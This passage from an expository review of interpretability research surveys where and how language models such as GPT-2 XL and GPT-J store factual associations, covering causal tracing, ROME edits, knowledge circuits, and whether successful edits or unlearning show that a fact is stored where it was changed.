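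Dai and colleagues had found most knowledge neurons in the topmost layers of BERT. Their result differs from that of causal tracing mainly because the two groups measured at different positions. Neurons at the answer position can work on the specific answer only in later layers, after attention has brought information about the subject there. Causal tracing also found strong effects in the upper layers at the last token, so a single model can show both patterns.

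Causal tracing also differs from attribution in favouring components that carry information about the particular subject. Attribution can pick out a neuron that promotes city names in general. Such a neuron will be about as active when noise obscures the words "Space Needle", because the rest of the prompt still implies that the answer is a city, so restoring its clean activation will have little effect.

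Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, provides some evidence that top-layer neurons do something more general than storing facts. Balogh applied the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts. Eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Removing neurons that support the answer should lower its probability, so this result is odd unless the ranking ignored the sign of the scores. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust predictions that attention has already assembled. However, the experiment covers one layer of a small model, and in BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons.

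### Writing a new fact into a layer

If a middle feed-forward layer maps subjects to their properties, it should be possible to change one entry in that mapping. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which alters the second matrix of a single feed-forward layer. They use "key" and "value" for whole vectors, not for the weights of one neuron. The key k is the vector of the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the layer's output at that token, Wk, where W is the second matrix. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME replaces W with a new matrix W′ that maps the landmark's key k\* to a chosen value v\* and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

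Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that training has made W the best overall fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

W′ should minimise the same error under the constraint W′k\* = v\*. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, which here is a vector, changes the condition to

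W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. This is convenient, because nobody has a list of the stored pairs. Writing C for KKᵀ leaves

(W′ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ, and therefore W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k\* and using the constraint gives the remaining unknown:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The numerator is the gap between the desired output and the current one. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, but it can still alter every weight in W, about ten million in GPT-2 XL. For any other key k, the output shifts by the gap multiplied by (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

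The matrix C records how heavily existing keys use each direction, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect in heavily used directions. Suppose keys have only two entries, C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k\* is (1, 1). Without C, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each receive 50% of the gap. With C, (1, 0), which lies in the heavily used direction, receives only 1% (0.01 / 1.01), while (0, 1), which lies in the rarely used direction, receives 99%.

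Meng and colleagues estimate C from activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. They obtain k\* by placing 50 short random texts before the subject's name and averaging the activations at its last token. For v\*, they use gradient descent to find an output that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris", with a penalty for changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a". They therefore construct a vector that produces the desired response in the rest of the network, rather than reading the value for Paris out of the model's memory.

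On a standard test of 10,000 question-and-answer facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. That test is easy because the new answers often already have a high probability under the model. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that initially have a lower probability under models than the true ones. The table gives results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the new object became more probable than the old one. The last shows how often the old object remained more probable for similar subjects to which it still applies, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

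| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

Fine-tuning either also changed the answer for similar subjects or failed to change it for paraphrases, and editing knowledge neurons hardly worked. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers rated text from ROME as more consistent with the inserted facts but somewhat less fluent than text from the restricted form of fine-tuning.

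Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, with a peak at the 18th. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with causal tracing as evidence that the facts are stored there, though Hase and colleagues later found that tracing a given fact gives almost no information about which layer is best for editing it. ROME also edits facts in only one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

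### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows where information about the subject matters, but not how the model gets from that information to a particular answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (28 layers, six billion weights) in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

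Only attention moves information between positions, so "Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" traced this movement by blocking attention between chosen positions. Its method, "attention knockout", sets the attention scores from the last position to certain earlier positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. The block covers several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J), because information blocked at one layer could otherwise pass through the next. Blocking access to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% and had the largest effect at lower layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject, even when the prompt mentions the relation first.

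The subject's representation changes a great deal before its information moves. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They roughly measured how much the vector encodes about the subject by calculating the share of the 50 words that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer had acted, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

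To find the source of this enrichment, they set the feed-forward or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. Removing early feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This supports the view that feed-forward layers supply the facts, but it points to lower layers than causal tracing had emphasised. The measure is loose, however, because a related word need not express a fact. For example, "Buddhist" and "Bangkok" were among the top words for the Indonesian president Sukarno.

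The last step selects one attribute from the many. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to what each block added at the last position and checked whether the top word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this was true of an attention block in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, and of a feed-forward block for 31.3%. In such cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention did not merely copy whatever was most prominent there. Replacing the enriched subject vector with its earlier-layer version reduced the extraction rate by up to half, which confirms that extraction depends on enrichment.

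Attention heads also seem to hold some facts. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone link one of the subject's tokens to the answer. About 150 heads in GPT-2 XL contained such links, and some contained hundreds. Both the enrichment and extraction stages therefore contain information about particular facts, which makes it hard to assign a fact to the feed-forward layers alone.

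The three steps form a short retrieval procedure: enrich the subject, bring the relation to the end of the prompt, and use it to extract the matching attribute. This resembles an algorithm because it works for many subjects and relations and computes intermediate quantities. But while the experiments show that early feed-forward layers turn a vector for "Iron Man" into one that yields "Marvel", they do not show how the weights perform this lookup. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tried to explain the lookup for athletes and their sports.

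### Answers as sums of partial evidence

In the three-step account, the relation helps to select an attribute of the subject. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that the relation also pushes directly towards possible answers. They studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They calculated how much each block raised or lowered the logit of a given word, and split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

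A head counted as a subject head for a given relation if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation's tokens did. Relation heads met the opposite condition, and mixed heads fell in between. For the Colosseum, subject heads favour words such as "Italy" and "Rome", while relation heads favour countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". Because both groups favour "Italy", their combined contributions can rank it first even if neither group does so alone. The feed-forward layers at the last position were a fourth source of contributions. They raised the logits of many answers of the right type without preferring the correct one, much like the value neuron in GPT2-large that promotes countries in general.

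A toy example from Chughtai and colleagues shows how such a sum can give a correct answer. To test whether a number is divisible by 6, one circuit adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant term subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, while 8 and 9 score −0.5 and 7 scores −1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

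This account also explains why a subject head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", which seems pointless. The irrelevant contribution does no harm if the relation's contributions are strong enough. Patching the main relation heads with activations from prompts about other subjects did not reduce performance on average, as one would expect if these heads ignore the subject. But Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it ranked in the top ten. They also found signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

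This account offers a partial explanation of the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A". Learning to enrich the representation of A and then extract B does not teach a model to recall A from B. This fits the finding that a ROME edit works in only one direction.

### Knowledge circuits

Several sources can contribute to an answer, so Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for whole circuits instead of single components. They represented GPT-2 Medium as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads, feed-forward layers, input and output. Each edge is one component's contribution to a later one's input. They went through the edges in order, set each contribution to zero, and permanently deleted the edge if the log probability of the correct answer fell by less than a threshold. They built one circuit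 for each kind of knowledge, such as countries and their languages.

The circuits contained less than 10% of the graph. On the facts used to build them, the full model ranked the correct answer in its top ten in 98% of cases on average, and the circuits running alone did so in 73%. A circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that it keeps, varied widely between relations. The circuits for capitals and for national languages lost no performance, but the one for the colour of a fruit's inside kept only 20%. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on separate test facts.

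Some circuits did better than the full model on those test facts. For national languages, the score rose from 16% to 75%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network had been adding noise. The additive account allows another explanation, that the circuit simply promotes names of languages. Such a circuit would often place the right language in the top ten, whether or not it contained the fact. For capitals, where there are many more candidates, both the circuit and the full model scored zero on the test facts.

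The main parts of the individual circuits resemble those in the earlier accounts. For "The official language of France is", one head in layer 14 brings in words such as "language", and another draws on "France" and already outputs "French" among other words. The feed-forward layer at layer 17 combines these contributions, and "French" becomes the top prediction. Yao and colleagues also compared circuits before and after ROME edits. In one case, a head that copied "controller" from the subject before the edit extracted the inserted answer, "Intel", afterward. The later part of the circuit stayed in use but received different information.

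### Differences between models and changes during training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from GPT-style models released between 2019 and 2023. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated the causal analysis on several model families. Early feed-forward layers were important for recall in GPT-based models, but recall depended more on attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The location of facts therefore depends partly on the architecture, and a result from GPT-2 XL may not apply to a newer model.

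In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how recall develops by training eight-layer models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes. The models first learned how common each answer was overall. Their performance then stalled at the level of a model with no knowledge of individuals before they learned which attributes belonged to which person. The length of the stall grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

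During the stall, the attention circuits for recall were taking shape. To test whether the lack of these circuits had caused the stall, Zucchet and colleagues saved attention patterns from one model at different stages and imposed them on a second model as it trained from scratch. The second model did not stall when it used patterns from after the first model's stall. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, because they favoured words indicating the type of attribute over the person's name. So the attention circuits form first and then speed up the learning of individual facts. Later training on new people quickly damaged the associations already in the feed-forward layers.

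*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) examined the language model OLMo-7B at 40 points in its training. It used 160 facts to trace which attention heads and feed-forward layers contributed to each prediction. Between the first snapshot and the final model, the number of contributing heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General-purpose heads dominated early, and more specialised ones appeared later. Accuracy reached 80% after about 104 billion tokens of training text for mostly geographical relations, but only after 293 billion for relations whose answers were people's names. How often facts occur in the training text probably contributes to such differences, because *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo recalled more frequent facts more reliably and that this link appeared early.

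Heads that contributed only to specific answers changed most. The overlap between those in the last intermediate snapshot and those in the final model was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But more than two thirds of training took place between these two points, so the low overlap doesn't show rapid turnover. Feed-forward layers seemed much more stable, though Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer as a single unit and applied a stricter threshold to it. A layer with thousands of neurons could keep the same general role while the neurons behind each fact changed completely.

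*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more radical alternative. The researchers trained one-layer transformers, including the subjects' embeddings, on artificial facts. Each embedding came to approximate a sum of vectors for all the subject's attributes, and the feed-forward layer used the relation to select one of them. When the researchers froze that layer and gave the subjects suitable embeddings for a new set of facts, the layer selected the right answers without retraining, which showed that it had learned a general selection procedure and that the facts themselves were in the embeddings.

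This reverses the roles in the key-value account, at least for a small model with one token per subject. Geva and colleagues found that the token embeddings in GPT-2 XL reveal few of a subject's attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in real models the summed representation may instead form at intermediate layers, especially for names with several tokens. A later feed-forward layer could then act as a simple selector, but earlier layers would still have to supply the attributes.

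## Does changing a fact at some place show that it is stored there?

Dai and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both offered successful edits as evidence about where models store facts. In these edits, a researcher changes the weights of a component that a localisation method has picked out, and the model then places the Space Needle in Paris, for example. We would expect this result if the component held the old answer, but we might also expect it if the component didn't.

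Because layers' outputs add up in the residual stream, one layer's contribution can outweigh another's. Suppose several middle layers together add 6 to the logit of "Seattle", and the logits of "Seattle" and "Paris" are otherwise equal. An edit to some other layer that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer, even though the middle layers still add their 6. (Real models are more complicated, because later layers' outputs depend on what earlier layers add.) A successful edit therefore shows that the edited component can change the answer. To argue that the component also supplied the original answer, one must at least know how well the same edit works elsewhere.

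### Editing works at almost every layer

Hase and colleagues made this comparison fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared only averages over many facts. Those averages could agree even if the best layer for editing each fact was unrelated to where tracing located it.

The test used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, normally edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9. Tracing placed many of the facts outside this range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, editing layer 6 should work best for facts that tracing places around layer 6.

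Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P(new answer, after) − P(new answer, before)) / (1 − P(new answer, before))

An edit that raises the new answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.89 / 0.99, or about 0.90. The tracing score used a similar scale. It was the share of the probability lost to noise that returned after restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers.

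At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

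ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects the poor results at the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. An edit that succeeds at nearly every layer can't show which one stores the fact, but it is also a weak test of tracing.

Hase and colleagues gave tracing a better chance in a broader set of experiments. They defined five editing problems, illustrated here with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

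| Editing problem | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise obscures the subject |
| Fact erasure | Lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Raise the probability of "Spain" further |
| Fact forcing | Make the model answer "Spain" even when noise obscures the subject |

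They attempted each one with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of restricted fine-tuning, which changed one layer or five. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 points more. The link was strongest for fact forcing, which uses the same noised input as tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing result. The erasure result is perhaps the most damaging, because knowing where a fact is should help most when the aim is to remove it. The findings also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

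Hase and colleagues suggest that edits succeed in layers where tracing doesn't find the fact because an edit to one layer can override information that accumulates over five or ten others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

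They did not conclude that causal tracing is worthless. It is used to find where the model's representations carry information about a fact, which may not be the best place to intervene when editing that fact. But if the two places differ, a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found.

### Is tracing the weak link?

The mismatch could also mean that tracing is a poor guide to where a fact is stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localisation and editing, gives examples of tracing results that depend on wording. For the Eiffel Tower, tracing pointed to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. For the Space Needle, it pointed to layer 18 or 14. These are only a few examples, but they resemble Chen and colleagues' finding that different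 phrasings of a fact often yield different knowledge neurons. The wording of a prompt can't change where a fact is stored in the weights, although it might change how the model retrieves it.

Tracing is a better guide to the general region than to the exact layers to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary left-to-right models with diffusion models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps. In two matched pairs of models with seven or eight billion weights, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. In the diffusion models, edits also worked best at that token and much worse at positions after the subject. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers, but the best range only partly matched the traced one, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying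 them.

Their study also shows that a failed edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Edits that inserted a single token worked about equally well in both kinds of model, but with longer answers they deteriorated much more sharply in the diffusion models. This happened because the researchers had optimised each edit only for a fully masked answer, whereas the model also has to handle partly filled ones. Optimising for those states as well restored much of the performance, so the edit's location was not the problem.

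### Facts or patterns of words?

Even if a component does store what an edit changes, what it stores may not be a fact. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. In "Carl cures ___ horses", for instance, BERT should give a higher probability to "those" than to "that".

The method found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones. Across 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun, it selected the singular neuron for 93% of those with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and the plural neuron for every combination with "these" or "those". It never selected either neuron for the opposite number. By several measures, these grammatical patterns were about as localised as facts, and their neurons were in the same upper layers.

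Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of words such as "both" and "several", as expected of a neuron for grammatical number. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together as well as the grammatical rule.

The intervention had little effect on BERT's actual choices. In the set of sentence pairs where Niu and colleagues found the largest drop for determiners, BERT preferred the correct determiner in 100% of pairs before the intervention and 94.8% after it. Editing facts in the same way is also unreliable. In an earlier evaluation that they cite, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer for 47.86% of CounterFact prompts in T5-XL but only 1.66% in GPT-J.

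Finding neurons for grammar shows that a component can pass the attribution test without storing a fact. It doesn't refute the idea that other neurons store facts, since the same layers could do both.

ROME is far more reliable on the prompt it edits, so Niu and colleagues tested whether its effects carry over to other statements of the same fact. After an edit that changed the capital of Canada to Rome, they checked whether the model also completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". They also tested synonyms by changing a person's field of work, say from philosophy to linguistics, and checking whether the model's output then described the person as a linguist.

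| Model | Edited relation | Success on the edited prompt | Test | Success on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.8% | Synonym | 52.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of | 96.4% | Reversal | 23.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital | 99.8% | Reversal | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Field of work | 100% | Synonym | 58.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital of | 100% | Reversal | 33.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital | 100% | Reversal | 33.6% |

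In another example, an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

A model that answers "Rome is the capital of Italy" fails the reversal test, but it hasn't contradicted the new fact, because that sentence is still true after the edit. The reversal curse also suggests that models may store the two directions of a fact separately, in which case ROME could have changed one real entry and left the other alone. The synonym results are harder to dismiss, although "toothache" and "tooth pain" also produce different keys in the edited layer. Together, the tests show that ROME changes something narrower than a person's belief about the world, but they don't rule out that the edited layer held something about the original answer.

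Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and that calling these patterns knowledge is, at best, an oversimplification. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but draw a different lesson. Hase and colleagues inferred that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues blame the narrow focus on feed-forward weights and expect that models would be easier to control if people understood whole circuits, including attention.

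### When the control group gets a weaker edit

The usual control for an edit is to edit random components instead, as Dai and colleagues did. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how this control can mislead. Its experiment concerns truthfulness and attention heads rather than single facts and feed-forward layers, but the same logic applies.

Wang and Veitch began with an existing method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method trains a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads where the classifier is most accurate. While the model writes, the method shifts each selected head's output in the direction from the average false answer to the average true one. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of the same size. The selected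 heads did significantly better, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is localised.

However, the method calculates its vectors from the same activations it uses to choose the heads. Where the classifier does badly, the vector is likely to be noisy too, so the random heads received a worse edit. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as one trained on all heads, and it often worked just as well at random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, although the classifier had not been particularly accurate at any of them.

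This weakens the control in the study of knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues used the same fixed procedure for every neuron, and it may have suited the random ones badly. The truthfulness experiment doesn't show that optimised edits to random feed-forward neurons would succeed, because a single fact is a more specific target than a general tendency. But ROME optimises its new output separately for each layer, and it succeeds at nearly all of them. An edit's success is weaker evidence of what was there before when the edit has more freedom to construct a new response.

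### How an edit can open an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda give a mechanism for such successes in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), based on the shape of a feed-forward layer. In GPT-2 Small, the layer's second matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the space of activations have no effect on the output. Activations can still differ along these directions from one prompt to the next, but these differences don't reach the rest of the model.

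Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

In normal operation, the third unit alone determines the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. In a run with x = 3, h is (3, 0, 3). Suppose we patch in activations from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two runs differ by 2 in the first unit and by 0 in the second. Patching along the combined direction spreads this difference equally over both units, adding 1 to each, and gives h = (4, 1, 3). The output is then 2·1 + 3 = 5, the same as if we had changed the input to 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the information.

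They found the same effect with facts in GPT-2 XL. They used optimisation to find a single direction in a feed-forward layer along which patching changed the answer to a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". The change disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the second matrix ignores. Patching the layer's entire activation also had a negligible effect. If the layer normally carried the landmark's location, replacing the entire activation should have had a larger effect than replacing one direction.

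A ROME edit can use such directions too. It adds a term to the second matrix that responds to a chosen pattern of activations, and this pattern can include differences that had no effect on the original matrix's output. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME edits by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that had no effect on the original matrix's output, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They expect suitable directions to exist in any feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whether or not the layer helps to recall the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts almost anywhere.

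A further experiment used a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. The researchers replaced a feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that changed the model's behaviour, even though random weights can't have stored anything about the task.

This explanation has limits. The match with ROME was closest in layers above those where Meng and colleagues found that edits generalise best, so it doesn't prove that their edits worked through dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that a layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, in which case the patch would separate them rather than create anything new. They consider this unlikely because it would have to happen in a great many layers. They also don't object to ROME using a dormant pathway, since an edit is meant to change the model.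 But ROME's success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

### Testing whether the old answer is gone

So far, an edit has mostly counted as successful if the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the benefits of choosing a better location appear in harder tests. They distinguish localisation methods that measure effects on the final output, such as causal tracing, from methods that look for the stage at which a model adds a subject's attributes to its representation of the subject. The first kind may pick out components that only extract the answer and put it into the required form. Editing those components would leave the model able to retrieve the fact in another way.

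The researchers worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One set of facts linked each of 1,567 athletes to one of three sports. To find the lookup stage for these facts, they trained classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the feed-forward layers over which accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this approach, so there they looked for feed-forward layers that affected the answer through the components that extract it. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to make the model give false answers. They compared the result with fine-tuning the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing or at random, and with fine-tuning the whole model.

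The differences were largest when the researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 individual athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more than 40% more often than models edited by any other method. In another test, the researchers retrained each model on the true sports of half of the edited athletes and then asked about the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup stage. Classifiers could still detect the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited with causal tracing, but much less often after lookup edits.

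These results answer part of the criticism by Hase and colleagues. Location can matter a great deal even if the rewrite score hardly changes, because the score can be the same whether the model has lost the fact or only stopped expressing it in one format. But most methods performed about equally when the task was to move all the players of one sport to golf. The retraining test was informative only for individual athletes, because none of the edited models recovered the old answers for CounterFact.

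Robust editing doesn't prove storage either. If all routes to an answer pass through an early stage, changing that stage affects them all, whether it stores the fact or only prepares the athlete's name for a later lookup. The classifiers help by showing that information about the sport becomes readable at this stage, but they don't show which weights hold it.

### Planting facts in known places

Nobody knows the correct location of a fact in a model trained in the usual way, so researchers can't check a localisation method directly. Judging one attribution method by another would only measure whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by deciding where the facts would go before the model learned them.

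The researchers continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, whereas ordinary text could change all of them. After training, they tried to make the models forget details such as phone numbers and birth cities for three groups while keeping those for the other three.

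Existing unlearning methods performed well when judged only by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the supposedly deleted details. When the researchers specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, it removed the details much more robustly. This is the most direct counterexample to the idea that changing a fact at some place shows it is stored there, because the existing methods changed the answers without targeting the weights that held the details. It also supports using robustness as a test of where a fact is stored, since edits to the right weights were more robust.

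The comparison is somewhat unfair to methods that select whole neurons or layers. The assigned weights were scattered at random, so each group had about 5% of the eligible weights in any layer, and no choice of layers could be precise. Ordinary training may arrange facts quite differently. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on models trained in the usual way, confining unlearning to selected weights. They rejected the assumption that finding and changing particular weights reliably removes the targeted knowledge.

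### Controls for a storage claim

Anyone who claims to have found where a model stores a fact should first define storage. In the experiment by Boglioni and colleagues, a fact is stored in the weights that changed when the model learned it. For Guo and colleagues, it is stored at the stage where the model adds the fact to its representation of the subject. These places can differ, because a model may look up a new fact using weights it learned long before.

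Researchers need to compare an edit with equally large edits elsewhere, including at random locations and at those the localisation method ranks low. They should optimise each edit separately, so that the chosen location doesn't do better only because the editing procedure suits it. If the other edits work just as well, the original edit's success isn't evidence of where the fact is stored.

Removing a fact is more informative than inserting a new one, because a strong new answer can hide an old one that is still there. After the removal, the old answer should stay absent when the question is reworded or reformatted, when researchers look for it in the activations with a classifier, and when the model relearns related facts. Even then, the researchers may only have damaged a pathway that the model uses to recall the fact. Testing other facts that rely on the same pathway can help rule this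 out. If the model loses Ireland's capital but still gives Ireland's currency and France's capital, it can evidently still process both "Ireland" and "capital".

The component should also affect the output when nobody has edited the model. For an intervention along one direction, Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and checking whether the effect survives. Patching the whole component is another check, though redundancy elsewhere in the model can hide a real contribution. The localisation method should also be able to find facts that researchers have planted in known places, preferably in whole neurons or layers if those are the units it is meant to identify.

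## Can the lookup of a stored fact be explained any further?

Editing and classifiers can narrow a fact down to a stage of the network, but they don't explain how the weights at that stage turn a name into an attribute. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind looked for such an explanation for one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They spent six to seven months on the project full-time, ruled out the simplest explanation and then essentially gave up. They came to suspect that the lookup has no readable explanation, for reasons that bear directly on how a fact differs from an algorithm.

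They studied Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that did the task well, with prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by a completed example about golf. From a larger list of athletes, they kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model assigned the right sport a probability above 50%, though a few of these could still be lucky guesses. Athletes were suitable because most names give little indication of the sport, and because the model has to combine the parts of a name. For example, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but we can't infer from this which sport someone called Michael Duncan plays.

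### Reducing the model to five layers

The Google DeepMind team first took each attention head and feed-forward layer in turn and replaced its direct contribution to the final logits with its contribution on a prompt about an athlete in another sport. Only a few components had much effect, mainly an attention head in layer 16 (counting from zero) that draws on the last token of the name. The team used this head's weights and the unembedding to calculate three fixed directions, one per sport. Using these directions to read the sport from the name's last token gave the right answer for 98% of athletes. The full model scored 100%, but only because of how the team had selected the athletes.

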